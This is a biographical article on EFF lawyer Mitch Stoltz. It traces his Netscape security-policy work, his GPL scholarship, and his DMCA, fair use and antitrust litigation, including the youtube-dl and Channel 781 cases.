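# Mitch Stoltz: Career and Legal Work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

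## Who is Mitch Stoltz, and how did he come to work at EFF?

Mitch Stoltz is the IP (intellectual property) Litigation Director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit in San Francisco. According to *Mitch Stoltz*, his EFF staff biography, he litigates copyright and trademark cases that bear on free speech, defending software developers, website owners, nonprofits and individual internet users. He also leads EFF's working group on antitrust and competition. Before he became a lawyer, he was a security engineer at Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers.

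EFF was founded in 1990 with the stated purpose of protecting the rights of people who use technology. By 2016 it had more than 30,000 dues-paying members, according to its *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Besides lawyers who bring lawsuits, EFF employs activists who work on legislation and technologists who write software, such as a browser extension that stops companies from tracking people across the web, so a former engineer with a law degree is a less unusual hire there than at most organisations that litigate.

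Much of Stoltz's work concerns two parts of US copyright law, fair use and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Writing on Techdirt in January 2026, Stoltz called it "a pillar of online speech protection". Under section 512 of the DMCA, a copyright owner can send an online service a takedown notice, which demands that it remove material. A service that follows the section's rules is protected from liability for what its users post. Section 1201 generally forbids circumvention, or bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Section 1202 forbids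 removing or changing the copyright information attached to a work, such as its author's name. The limits of section 1202 are still in dispute. In *EFF to Court*, McSherry describes a newspaper company's claim that merely altering a web address violates it.

### Netscape and the argument over hidden bugs

Stoltz studied public policy analysis and computer science at Pomona College in California. He also co-founded a student television station there, according to InfoconDB's *Mitch Stoltz*, a conference speaker's profile from his early years at EFF. His biographies differ on his title at Netscape. That profile lists him as "Chief Security Engineer at Netscape Communications and Mozilla.org", and EFF used the same title when it announced his hiring. Later versions, including CircleID's *Mitch Stoltz* and EFF's current page, list him as "security engineer". Project documents from the time show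 what he did but don't settle which title was formal.

Netscape's engineers and outside volunteers developed the browser's code together in the open source project Mozilla. Around 2000, in *security audit of mozilla code*, a developer posting as dmosedale proposed checking the code for security flaws, perhaps with a public campaign inviting people to crack it. The job passed to Stoltz, who liked the idea but postponed it because he and many of the Netscape engineers he needed were swamped. He later planned a series of reviews inside Netscape, asked for advice on involving the volunteers, and said he would look into reviving the company's bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting flaws. He closed the request about two years after it opened, with a review under way.

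It was harder to decide who should know about a security flaw before it was fixed. Mozilla's bug database, Bugzilla, was public, but Netscape's staff could mark a report "Netscape Confidential". The label was meant to protect the company's proprietary information, but over time staff also used it to hide security flaws. In March 2000 a post by the developer Mike Shaver started a public dispute about the practice. Frank Hecker, who wrote much of the resulting policy, later recorded the arguments. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every flaw published at once so that users could protect themselves and as many programmers as possible could work on a fix, while opponents replied that attackers also read bug reports.

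The usual compromise in the software industry was to warn the vendor privately about a security flaw and give it a few weeks before going public. Hecker saw that this did not suit an open source project, which has no single vendor because anyone can fix and distribute the code. A rule that favoured Netscape and its owner AOL would have been hard to defend to other companies building on the same code. But the developer Dan Veditz pointed out that if flaws were published immediately, companies would stop entering them in Bugzilla and handle them in-house, and the public would learn less than before.

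A rule that Hecker calls a "policy hack" broke the deadlock. A report of a security flaw could be confidential, but the person who reported it could make it public. Hecker credits the idea to either Stoltz or Asa Dotzler, another Mozilla contributor, but cannot remember which. Although anyone who found a flaw could already publish it on another website, the rule gave them a reason to bring it to Mozilla first. They could also follow the private discussion and see whether anyone was working on the flaw, which put pressure on any company inclined to delay a fix.

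Stoltz did much of the drafting around the rule, whoever thought of it. Mozilla (2001) circulated a sixth draft that October with a covering note from Stoltz, who was to run the project's security work as "module owner". He proposed a public page of known vulnerabilities, an idea he credited to a contributor called Gerv. A trusted group would agree how much was safe to reveal about each flaw, and distributors could tell their users only that much. Later that month, Hecker's *Handling Mozilla Security Bugs* built on a further draft by Stoltz and gave the module owner a new duty. Reporters could still make their own reports public, but they might forget to and leave the flaws hidden for good, so the module owner now had to see that flaws were disclosed in reasonable time.

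Hecker (2001), in *Handling Mozilla security bugs, version 1.0*, announced the finished policy on 5 November and thanked Stoltz for volunteering. The next morning a contributor named Ben Bucksch objected that the policy neither guaranteed users a warning about every severe flaw nor set a deadline for fixing one. He wanted to force disclosure after about two weeks, with exceptions. Stoltz replied bluntly the same day that warning people about every flaw, even one with no workaround, was bad for most users. He called fixed deadlines unrealistic and said "we will never agree to it". Anyone who found Netscape too slow could fix the bug or pay someone else to, which he called the beauty of open source. But he said the project might move towards issuing more warnings if Netscape did not press him to release less. That remark shows his position fairly well, as he was openly mediating between the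 public and Netscape, which paid his salary.

Two readers later pointed out a weakness in the scheme to Hecker. Mozilla's code was public even when the bug report was not, so an attacker could study the fixes to work out the flaw. Mozilla still kept the central rule, in version 1.1 of the policy, that the original reporter can make a confidential report public.

### "The Penguin Paradox"

Stoltz went on to Boston University School of Law. InfoconDB also lists internships at the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, and in the office of Massachusetts State Senator Jack Hart. In 2005, a year before he was due to graduate, he published a long article in the university's law review about a weakness in the licence that covers Linux, the free operating system.

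That licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which the programmer Richard Stallman wrote to keep software open. Anyone may copy and change a GPL program, provided that they pass on the source code (its human-readable text) and release any derivative work on the same terms. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, and making one generally requires permission from the existing work's owner. In *The Penguin Paradox*, Stoltz argues that the GPL can rest on copyright alone, without a contract, because a programmer who ignores the conditions has no permission and therefore infringes. On this view, the GPL reaches exactly as far as the legal definition of a derivative work, and a programmer whose work falls outside that definition needs no permission and can ignore the conditions.

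Finding the line is hard because people usually extend a big program without rewriting it. They write a separate module that adds some function and link it to the program. In static linking, the programmer compiles the two into one file, which is almost certainly a derivative work because it contains the whole GPL program. In dynamic linking, the module stays in its own file and the two connect only when a user runs them. Stoltz compares the two methods to lawnmowers. A petrol mower leaves the factory with its motor attached, while an electric one comes without a power source and works from any compatible socket. A dynamically linked module may contain only a little interface code from the original program, which is the equivalent of the plug.

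Free software developers disagreed about such modules. Stallman seemed to think that most or all of them were derivative works. Linus Torvalds, who wrote the core of Linux, would have counted only modules so specific to Linux that they made no sense without it.

The older court rulings would have suited Stallman. In 1986 a federal court in Texas stopped a company from selling its own story tapes for Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear, even though the stories were new. In 1983 an appeals court had upheld a similar order against circuit boards that made an arcade game run faster. In both cases the judges looked at what the combined product did. A bear playing a new tape still looks and moves like the same bear, so by that reasoning almost any add-on infringes.

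From 1992, courts moved the other way. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a games company could copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible cartridges. Accolade needed no licence, even though Sega had offered one. In 2000 the same court protected a company that had copied Sony's code to build software that played PlayStation games on a personal computer. The judges wanted programmers to be able to learn from existing software. They were also wary of network effects, the value a product gains because many other things work with it. On this view, the maker of a popular system has no right to collect that value by controlling who may connect to it. Stoltz calls the result the "linking exemption".

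He thought this was sensible for most software, but it left a large loophole in the GPL, which he illustrated with device drivers, the modules that let a computer operate hardware such as a printer or a disk drive. A programmer can take a driver written for another operating system and "wrap" it in compatibility code so that it loads into the Linux kernel, the core of the system. The underlying driver could still be used on other systems. Stoltz compared the wrapped driver to Accolade's cartridges, which combined a game that could run on other machines with a small amount of code specific to Sega. Because the two parts can be separated, the wrapped driver is probably not a derivative work of Linux, and its author can sell it under a proprietary licence and keep the source code secret.

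One secret driver does little harm, but Stoltz worried about what would happen if many people did the same, since almost any improvement to a program can be written as a module. Users would come to depend on the closed modules. The core would still be free, but nobody could do much with it alone. Programmers would also lose a reason to choose the GPL for their own work, because they could build on everyone else's GPL code without doing so.

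He did find cases that went against his view. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a seller of extra levels for the game *Duke Nukem*, partly because the files worked with no other game, which is close to Torvalds's test. In a 1992 case, a court protected Nintendo's compatibility code because it was elaborate and arbitrary. GPL developers could in theory get the same protection by making their interfaces needlessly complicated, but Stoltz disliked this idea because such interfaces would be slower and more prone to errors. He concluded that most modules fell outside these exceptions anyway.

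The obvious remedy, returning to the 1980s rule that nearly every add-on is a derivative work, would strengthen the GPL but give the same power to the companies whose conduct it was written to resist. The GPL would cover nearly every module for a GPL program, but courts would presumably apply the rule to all software. The maker of a proprietary operating system or browser could then decide who may write programs for it, and free software developers would be among those shut out. A ruling that restrains those companies would also weaken the GPL.

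Stoltz proposed that courts treat GPL code differently, in two steps. The first was to narrow fair use for people who link closed modules to it. He argued that the reasons judges had given for allowing compatible products supported the opposite result here. In his view, students learn more from open source code, and closed modules put some code out of their reach. Closed modules also keep outsiders from checking that code for security flaws, a concern that fits his earlier job. The judges in *Sega* had noted that Accolade was not avoiding a customary fee. Stoltz argued that free software developers do have a customary fee, which is the promise to share improvements on the same terms. He also argued that network effects should be judged differently when they draw more code into a common pool.

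This first step would have had little effect by itself, because fair use is a defence and matters only if there is infringement. Under the newer cases, many linked modules do not infringe. So the second step was to apply a broader definition of a derivative work where the original program is under the GPL, which would bring those modules back under the licence.

Stoltz acknowledged the difficulties. Judges have much more discretion over fair use than over a basic definition in the statute, and he admitted that letting a program's licence decide what counts as a derivative of it "seems like a stretch". Many companies already sold GPL and proprietary software linked together, and courts might prefer not to interfere because the companies' revenue might be funding free software development. A stronger GPL could also favour large companies over small ones, since a company like Red Hat, a major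 distributor of Linux, could take code that smaller rivals had been forced to release and earn more from it than they did.

The licence-based definition looks like the weakest part. Some owners offer the same program under both the GPL and a commercial licence, so the same module might be derivative or independent depending on which copy its author started from. His forecast was also untested, because no US court had yet ruled on a copyright claim involving the GPL. His account of the problem is stronger than his proposed solution and does not depend on it.

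Before he joined EFF, Stoltz asked courts to narrow fair use, but only where he thought this would keep more code open to the public. For proprietary software, he accepted a broad fair use defence for people who make compatible products.

### Constantine Cannon and EFF

After law school, Stoltz became an associate at Constantine Cannon LLP in Washington, where he worked on copyright and antitrust litigation for technology clients. That combination was normal at the office. The firm's profile of Seth D. Greenstein, a partner there, describes copyright, patent and antitrust cases over software, as well as work for digital music services in royalty-rate proceedings. No public source names a matter that Stoltz handled at the firm or gives the dates he joined and left.

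Stoltz joined EFF in early 2012 as a Staff Attorney. His work covered copyright, trademark, trade secrets and patents. One of his first tasks was to work on the DMCA exemptions EFF had requested from the Copyright Office, including those for jailbreaking (removing a manufacturer's limits on what software a device can run).

He became a Senior Staff Attorney in the following years, but the exact date is unclear. CircleID gives him that title on a profile he opened in February 2017, though the text may have been written later. EFF still listed him as Senior Staff Attorney on 5 November 2021. By 7 May 2022, EFF listed him as Competition Director, in charge of its antitrust and competition work. He still held that post on 6 December 2022, when EFF said he also litigated copyright and trademark cases, and he became IP Litigation Director some time after that.

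## What has he done at EFF on copyright and the DMCA?

Stoltz's first public role at EFF was in the exemption rulemaking. In 2010 the Librarian of Congress had allowed people to jailbreak their smartphones, but each exemption expired at the next round unless someone proved the need for it again. For the 2012 round, EFF asked to keep the phone exemption and extend it to tablets and video game consoles. It also asked for legal protection for artists and critics who copy excerpts from DVDs and online services into remix videos.

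While the Copyright Office was still taking public comments, Stoltz told the technology news site Engadget that manufacturers had used section 1201 to shut out competing products, often where infringement was not the real concern. Many of the comments compared a ban on jailbreaking to welding a car's bonnet shut. One commenter needed a modified console to show DVDs in a way that suited his autistic child. Stoltz doubted that any console maker would serve such a small market.

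He also disliked the procedure. The Office wanted detailed evidence and held hearings, so seeking an exemption was a job for lawyers. EFF had once stopped proposing exemptions because it thought the process was unfair. Stoltz thought Congress should have let people break locks for lawful purposes, though he admitted that this was "pretty clearly not how the law was written".

Adding consoles risked bringing in new opponents. In *Q&A*, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who had written a book on hacking the Xbox and was campaigning for the exemptions, told Wiens that he expected the Office to refuse anything sweeping. He said supporters had therefore requested consoles separately from phones and tablets, so that officials could accept one request and reject the other.

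Sony and the Entertainment Software Association, which represents game publishers, opposed the console request. They argued that a console's lock protects the games as well as the machine's own software, and that breaking it leads to piracy. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, largely agreed. In October 2012 she advised against the exemption, reasoning that a jailbroken console was no longer a secure platform for selling games. She also rejected tablets, because she thought the category was too vague and might include e-book readers, handheld game machines and even laptops. The Librarian renewed the phone exemption, so an owner could jailbreak an iPhone but not an iPad, although Apple put the same kind of lock on both. The Librarian also widened the exemption for remix videos to cover clips from online services.

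Stoltz had told Engadget that the DMCA was being used where "copyright infringement really isn't the issue". This argument was harder to defend for consoles than for phones, because game publishers rely on the console's lock to protect their copyrighted work. The objection to tablets was mostly about drafting, which EFF could fix.

EFF tried to do so in the next round. In February 2015, Stoltz, McSherry and Walsh asked for another renewal for phones in *Comment of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which lists Stoltz first. In a companion filing, EFF proposed adding devices whose operating systems were designed mainly for mobile use, but not those designed mainly for media consumption. That definition includes tablets but would exclude a plain e-book reader.

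Much of the phone filing explains the locks. An iPhone runs only programs that carry Apple's digital signature. Android phones accept programs from any source, but the bootloader, the software that starts the phone, will not load a modified operating system. Android owners also lack "root" privileges, or full administrative access, so they cannot delete unwanted programs that the manufacturer or phone company installed. To jailbreak either kind of phone, people generally find a security flaw, the sort of bug Stoltz once worked to remove from browsers, and use it to change a small part of the built-in software.

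The three lawyers used figures from Cydia, an unofficial shop for iPhone software, to show demand. Between 11.9 and 16.3 million Apple devices in the US had registered with it from 2012 to 2014, and it offered about 6,500 programs. The lawyers conceded that a jailbroken phone contains a derivative work, the central concept in "The Penguin Paradox". But they argued that the change was fair use because its purpose was interoperability, as the Copyright Office had already accepted in 2010 and 2012.

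That October the Librarian renewed the phone exemption and extended it to tablets. Later rounds added voice assistants, then streaming boxes and routers. EFF (2017) filed jailbreaking comments again for the 2018 round, but its public listing names no author, so Stoltz's role in them is unclear. The current exemptions date from October 2024 and run until October 2027. Since the 2018 round, the Office has accepted a short petition to renew an existing exemption unless someone raises a serious objection, which addresses part of Stoltz's complaint from 2012. The jailbreaking exemptions still don't cover consoles, whose owners may bypass the lock only to repair a disc drive.

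### Safety standards that became law

Fair use was also the main issue in a long case about access to the law. Private organisations write many technical safety standards, such as rules for wiring a building, and governments make them binding by citing them in regulations. The organisations still claim copyright in the text and sell copies. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit founded by Carl Malamud, put hundreds of these standards online for free. In 2013, three of the publishers sued it: the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), the National Fire Protection Association and ASHRAE, which writes standards for heating and cooling.

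Stoltz was one of several lawyers who defended Public.Resource.Org. A biography from his time as a Senior Staff Attorney at EFF lists "litigation on the copyright status of mandatory safety codes" among his recent projects. The publishers' best argument was that standards are expensive to write and revise, sales help pay for this work, and few people will buy a document they can download for free. If that income disappeared, governments might have to write the rules themselves at public expense. The publishers also pointed out that they already let people read many of the standards online for free, though not download them.

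A trial judge sided with the publishers in 2017, but the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back the next year. In September 2023 the appeals court held that noncommercial posting of standards that are part of the law is fair use. The judges took the funding argument seriously but found little evidence for it. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, yet the publishers had no economic analysis showing that this had reduced their sales, and ASTM's sales had risen. Publishers also revise their standards faster than governments update regulations, so customers who want the newest version still have to buy it. The ruling left the copyrights in place, and a company that sold copies would need a different defence.

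### youtube-dl and the "rolling cipher"

In October 2020 GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, removed youtube-dl, a free program for downloading videos from YouTube and other sites. It acted on a notice from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group. TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software* quotes the notice, in which the RIAA said the program's "clear purpose" was to circumvent YouTube's protections and copy the labels' music. As evidence, the RIAA cited a file in the source code that named songs by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop. It also relied on a German ruling that YouTube's "rolling cipher" was an effective protection measure under EU law.

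The notice was unusual because section 512 is for removing infringing material, and youtube-dl contained none of the labels' recordings. The RIAA was instead relying on section 1201, which also bans distributing circumvention tools. No exemption could have helped the developers, because the Librarian of Congress can only grant exemptions for the act of circumvention, not for supplying the tools.

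Stoltz alone signed the reply for youtube-dl's maintainers, EFF's *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020). He explained that when someone requests certain videos, YouTube sends the browser a small program in JavaScript, which all common browsers understand. The program calculates a number that the browser includes in the web address it uses to request the video. youtube-dl runs the same program and sends back the same number. It needs no password or secret key, and the video itself is not encrypted. Stoltz compared this to the door in *The Lord of the Rings* that has its password written on it and opens when travellers who can read the inscription say "friend".

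He therefore argued that youtube-dl did not circumvent anything. Under the statute, circumventing a lock means doing something such as decrypting, avoiding or disabling it, and youtube-dl used YouTube's mechanism as any browser would. He cited a 2020 appeals court decision that using a publicly available password is not circumvention. He contrasted YouTube's mechanism with the encryption on DVDs and on services such as Netflix, where players need secret keys that manufacturers receive only if they sign a licence. He thought the German court had wrongly treated JavaScript as beyond an ordinary user's abilities, since every browser handles it automatically. The songs appeared in the file's automated tests, which streamed a few seconds of each video to check that the program worked. Stoltz called this fair use, but the maintainers replaced the songs anyway.

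GitHub restored the project, so Stoltz's clients got everything they needed without a court ruling. According to EFF, GitHub also promised that technical experts would review future accusations of circumvention and that developers could dispute them before losing their code.

The RIAA's best answer came in a related case. Yout.com, another service for saving YouTube videos, sued the RIAA in 2020, seeking a ruling that the service was legal. Van der Sar (2025) reported in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* that the RIAA said Yout was confusing the right to watch a stream with the right to download the file. The statute also doesn't require a lock to be strong. Huang said in the 2012 interview that the protection could be crude or flawed and still count. If he was right, it may not matter much that YouTube gives its code to everyone, which was Stoltz's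 central point.

A trial judge dismissed Yout's case in 2022 because Yout had not shown that it avoided circumvention. Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiff-Appellant*, Stoltz (2023) asked the court to reverse the dismissal. The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, when the Supreme Court narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Yout asked the Second Circuit to consider that decision. According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, the RIAA responded that section 1201 is a separate law and can prohibit a tool even if it has lawful uses.

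Two other courts considered the rolling cipher in 2026, and both let the claims go ahead. In January a judge in California held that a video could have an access control even though anyone could watch it. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, objected that nearly every modern website uses temporary addresses and similar measures, so ordinary data collection could start to look like circumvention.

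The April ruling bears more directly on Stoltz's letter. It came in a suit by record companies against the maker of Udio, an AI music generator. Udio's maker argued that the cipher controls copying, not access, which matters because the ban on the act of circumvention covers only access controls. The judge disagreed and relied on the DVD cases, a comparison Stoltz had rejected. But Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) notes that the complaint did not explain the cipher in enough detail to settle whether it differs from DVD encryption, and that the defendant can raise the point again. Courts seem to be moving away from Stoltz's reading, though neither of these two has yet tested his technical account against evidence.

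### Channel 781 and wrongful takedown notices

Stoltz's most recent major case tests how much section 512(f) of the DMCA protects people who lose videos to false copyright claims. That section lets them sue the sender of a claim for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes.

Channel 781 News is a volunteer group that reports on local politics in Waltham, Massachusetts. It posts short clips of city government meetings on YouTube, using recordings made by Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC), a public access television station. In September 2023, WCAC sent YouTube three takedown notices covering fifteen clips. YouTube removed the clips and disabled the group's account, days before a local election. The clips stayed down for two months, until EFF intervened.

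Channel 781 News then filed its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2024) in July 2024, represented by EFF and the law firm Brown Rudnick. In EFF's announcement, Stoltz said, "Phony copyright claims must never subvert the public's right to know." The announcement gave his title as Intellectual Property Litigation Director, which helps to date his move to that post.

Anyone who sends a takedown notice must state a good faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a case about a home video of a dancing toddler, the Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that senders must therefore consider fair use first, though it did not require a thorough analysis. Goldman (2025) reports in *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos* that the judge in Massachusetts let Channel 781's claim proceed on 6 January 2025. Channel 781 News (2025) asked for judgment without a trial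 that December, after WCAC had made the same request for itself.

In *Fair Use Is A Right. Ignoring It Has Consequences*, Stoltz (2026) argued that WCAC had ignored three of the four fair use factors. Its recordings were plain records of public meetings, the clips were short, and they cost the station no money. WCAC had considered the fourth factor, the purpose of the use, but asked only whether the group had edited the footage or put it into a longer programme. Stoltz thought that selecting a moment and giving it a new title was enough to change its purpose.

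He worries more broadly that copyright claims can silence lawful speech before anyone has proved infringement. In April 2024 he opposed a proposal by the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, for a law letting courts order internet providers to block whole websites. Stoltz pointed to a hip hop blog that record labels and US immigration officials had kept offline for over a year without showing that it infringed. No judge was involved in the Waltham takedown.

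WCAC's strongest argument was that section 512(f) punishes only knowing misrepresentation, and that its staff had sincerely tried to apply the law. Chris Wangler, the employee who sent the notices, had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He told a colleague that some of the group's videos might be fair use, but not those that copied the station's footage without editing or commentary. WCAC then sent notices only for the second kind. This is good evidence of sincerity, because a station that only wanted to silence its critics would have had little reason to leave any of their videos out.

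The judge ruled for WCAC on 18 August 2026. Goldman, in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, quotes her conclusion that no reasonable jury could find the station had lacked a subjective good faith belief. It didn't matter whether WCAC also had political motives. The judge accepted that Wangler's analysis "may have been deficient" and said she might have reached the opposite conclusion on fair use. So a sender has to consider fair use, but under this ruling a sincere attempt is enough, even if the result is unreasonable.

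On 3 September, Gedlu (2026) announced in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* that EFF planned to appeal. EFF wants the law to require that people who send takedown notices have a reasonable, as well as sincere, belief that the material infringes copyright. It also argues that WCAC should have lost under the judge's own test, because there was evidence that the station thought people generally needed permission to reuse its footage. The notices came shortly after Channel 781 posted a campaign statement by the mayor that WCAC had put online by mistake.

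Goldman, a law professor who has followed these cases for years, was not surprised by the result. After the *Lenz* decision, he had predicted that a sender could escape liability by testifying that he had considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. Plaintiffs do occasionally win, though. In October 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a bookseller's claim of good faith as "willful blindness" because the bookseller had relied entirely on his suppliers' word that his books were lawful. Wangler, by contrast, had looked into the question. EFF's appeal would go to the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and isn't bound by the Ninth Circuit decisions that the judge in Wangler's case followed.

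## Why does a copyright lawyer also lead EFF's antitrust work?

Copyright and antitrust law overlap when a company uses its copyrights to shut out competitors. People who make a product that works with someone else's often have to copy code or bypass a digital lock, and people who offer a new way to watch television have to transmit someone else's programmes. A dominant company can then sue for infringement when its real concern is competition. Stoltz had written about a version of this problem in "The Penguin Paradox", and he had practised antitrust law before he joined EFF.

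The working group he leads does litigation, legislative advocacy, education and policy analysis. EFF says its purpose is to address the harm that monopolies do to users' rights and innovation. Much of Stoltz's own antitrust work consists of amicus briefs, comments to regulators and articles, so he has mostly tried to influence cases and rules that others controlled.

### Interoperability as a remedy

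Stoltz explained the link most fully in *Interoperability as a Remedy in Antitrust Cases* (2022), written while he was Competition Director. He argued that many people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, even if they dislike the service. He imagined a rival network called User Republic, whose members could read their friends' Facebook posts and exchange messages with them. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch, and Facebook would have to compete on privacy and moderation. He doubted that fines would achieve this. A recent European fine against Google, of $4.12 billion, came to about 1.5 per cent of its 2021 revenue.

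Stoltz described several orders a court could issue against a dominant company. One order could require the company to make a feature such as private messaging work with any rival that asks, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does. That leaves the engineering to the company, but someone has to check compliance and update the order when people move from text to video. Requiring the company to use an existing technical standard would make compliance easier to check, though the standard may go out of date.

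A court could also bar the company from interfering with people who work out how to connect without its help. Companies often threaten makers of compatible products with copyright, patent or anti-hacking claims, and Stoltz wanted courts to be able to stop a dominant company from making such claims against genuine competitors. He pointed to Cydia, the unofficial iPhone app store, which offered copy and paste and alternative keyboards before Apple added them to its own software.

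The main objection is that a rival that connects to Facebook can misuse the private data it receives. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Facebook closed an interface that outside apps had used. Stoltz noted that Facebook kept collecting the same data for itself. His criticism is fair, but the risk from outside access remains.

His practical answer was a national privacy law binding every company. Until Congress passed one, he would let a platform with evidence of a concrete risk refuse a particular app. In an emergency, the platform could cut off access immediately and justify the decision afterwards. He took the idea from the Federal Communications Commission's 1968 *Carterfone* decision. AT&T had claimed it needed to control every device on the telephone network, but the commission held that the company could exclude a device only by showing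 actual harm. The comparison is limited because a leak of messages cannot be undone the way a faulty telephone can be unplugged.

Other contributors to the same journal issue were more sceptical of legal mandates. According to Competition Policy International's *TechREG Interoperability November 2022* (2022), Luke Hogg thought most of the proposed laws were too punitive and preferred to encourage new companies to connect to the dominant platforms. This approach is close to Stoltz's idea of banning interference.

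EFF faced the privacy problem again in March 2025, after a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. EFF supported most of the government's proposed remedies, including a sale of the Chrome browser with privacy safeguards. But it called forcing Google to share people's search queries "a dangerous path" and doubted that any compromise could both protect privacy well and help competitors much. Google's filter for a similar European requirement removed about 97 per cent of the data. That September the judge refused to order a sale of Chrome or Android, Google's phone operating system, but banned exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

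### App stores

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of phone apps. Apple allowed iPhone owners to install apps only from its own store, required developers to use its payment system and charged a 30 per cent commission. The trial judge found that Apple's rules harmed competition but upheld them. In January 2022 Stoltz was counsel of record on the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision.

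One dispute was whether competition from Android phones restrains Apple. If people know about Apple's rules and buy iPhones anyway, the rules may be part of a product they like. Stoltz argued that buyers cannot work out what the rules will cost them. They don't know which apps they will want over the life of the phone, and they never see the commission because developers pay it. Most apps also cost about the same on Android, so comparing prices would not help.

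Apple's main defence was that its control keeps users safe. Stoltz replied that people face different threats. Someone worried about fraud may be happy to let Apple decide, while someone hiding from an abusive partner or a repressive government may need an app that Apple refuses to carry. Apple had removed an app that could warn owners of possible surveillance software on their phones. Stoltz preferred the Mac system, where Apple checks programs for security but developers can distribute them outside its store. However, Apple reviews Mac programs less thoroughly, so copying that system exactly would have weakened the checks.

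The Ninth Circuit sided with Apple in 2023, accepting that the restrictions gave people a safe and trusted place to buy apps. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* later cited this finding in Google's defence.

Epic did better against Google. A jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution on Android, and the trial judge ordered it to carry rival app stores inside its Play Store and share its app catalogue with them. On appeal, Stoltz represented EFF as an amicus supporting the order. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025), a unanimous court upheld the verdict and the order on 31 July. The court relied largely on the jury's findings about Android, which Google licenses to hundreds of phone makers, whereas Apple doesn't license its system. The ruling therefore doesn't show that the judges had accepted Stoltz's view of security.

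Security specialists continued to object. CCPL (2025), the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warned the Supreme Court that November that criminals would exploit the shared catalogue and links to unvetted software. In the Ninth Circuit, EFF answered security objections by arguing that Google offered "feudal security", in which people depend on a monopolist's whims, and that some rival stores might vet apps better. EFF also said that the risks of the change could be reduced and would fade as people learned who stood behind their apps, which amounts to admitting that some people may be less safe at first. In Europe, Landis, Bietti and Park (2025) found that big technology companies likewise justified much of their resistance to interoperability on security grounds.

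The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in September 2025 and let the order take effect, according to Perkins Coie's *The Bug* (2026). By April 2026, the trial judge had received a proposal to modify the order. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, supported the change and objected that catalogue sharing took away developers' control over where their apps appear. The Google appeal is Stoltz's most recent confirmed antitrust case.

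### Merger review

Stoltz has also argued for stopping some monopolies before they form. In early 2020 the US antitrust agencies asked for comments on draft guidelines for vertical mergers, in which a company buys a supplier or another business that is not a direct rival. Stoltz and Ernesto Falcon, EFF's senior legislative counsel, signed the *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which opposed a proposed threshold that would have spared many mergers from scrutiny if the companies had less than 20 per cent of the market. The comments also asked the agencies to consider whether a small company might become a serious competitor if nobody bought it, and whether combining two companies' data would keep others out.

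Stoltz and Falcon's main example was Facebook, which bought Onavo, whose software showed what other apps people used. They said this data had alerted Facebook to the threat from Instagram and WhatsApp before regulators could see it. The timing fits WhatsApp, but Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, the year before it bought Onavo.

Investors worry that strict merger rules will reduce funding for startups, because selling to a large company is a common way to earn back their money. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2023) made this argument against a later draft of the guidelines. Stoltz and Falcon had already answered it in 2020, saying that investors were avoiding a "kill zone" around the big companies' businesses and that startups which did get funding were increasingly designed to be bought. Both sides could be right, since blocking sales might reduce investment at first but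 encourage more independent companies in the long run. The 2020 comments did not estimate either effect.

### Locast

The Locast case involved both of Stoltz's fields, copyright and antitrust. US broadcasters must make their local programmes available for free, but people with poor reception often pay a cable or satellite company to get them. Locast, run by the nonprofit Sports Fans Coalition NY, streamed local channels over the internet and asked viewers for donations. ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox sued in 2019. According to Consumer Reports, they compared Locast to Aereo, a commercial streaming service that had lost in the Supreme Court five years earlier.

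Locast relied on an exception that lets nonprofits retransmit broadcasts if they have no commercial purpose and charge only enough to cover their costs. Locast also countersued the networks under federal and New York competition law, as TVNewsCheck reported. It called their copyright suit a sham and accused them of jointly threatening companies that might support it, according to Techdirt's *Nonprofit TV Service Locast Accuses Big Four Broadcasters Of Collusion* (2019). Locast said this intimidation had cost it a $750,000 donation from RCN, a cable company. The networks answered that Locast was trying to distract the court from its own infringement, according to Light Reading's *US Broadcasters Move to Squash Locast's Counterclaims*.

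Those competition claims were not Stoltz's work, because Locast filed them before EFF joined its defence in 2020 alongside the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe. But he made a related point when EFF announced that it was joining, saying that some broadcasters wanted to use copyright to "force people to buy expensive pay-TV services" for local news and sports.

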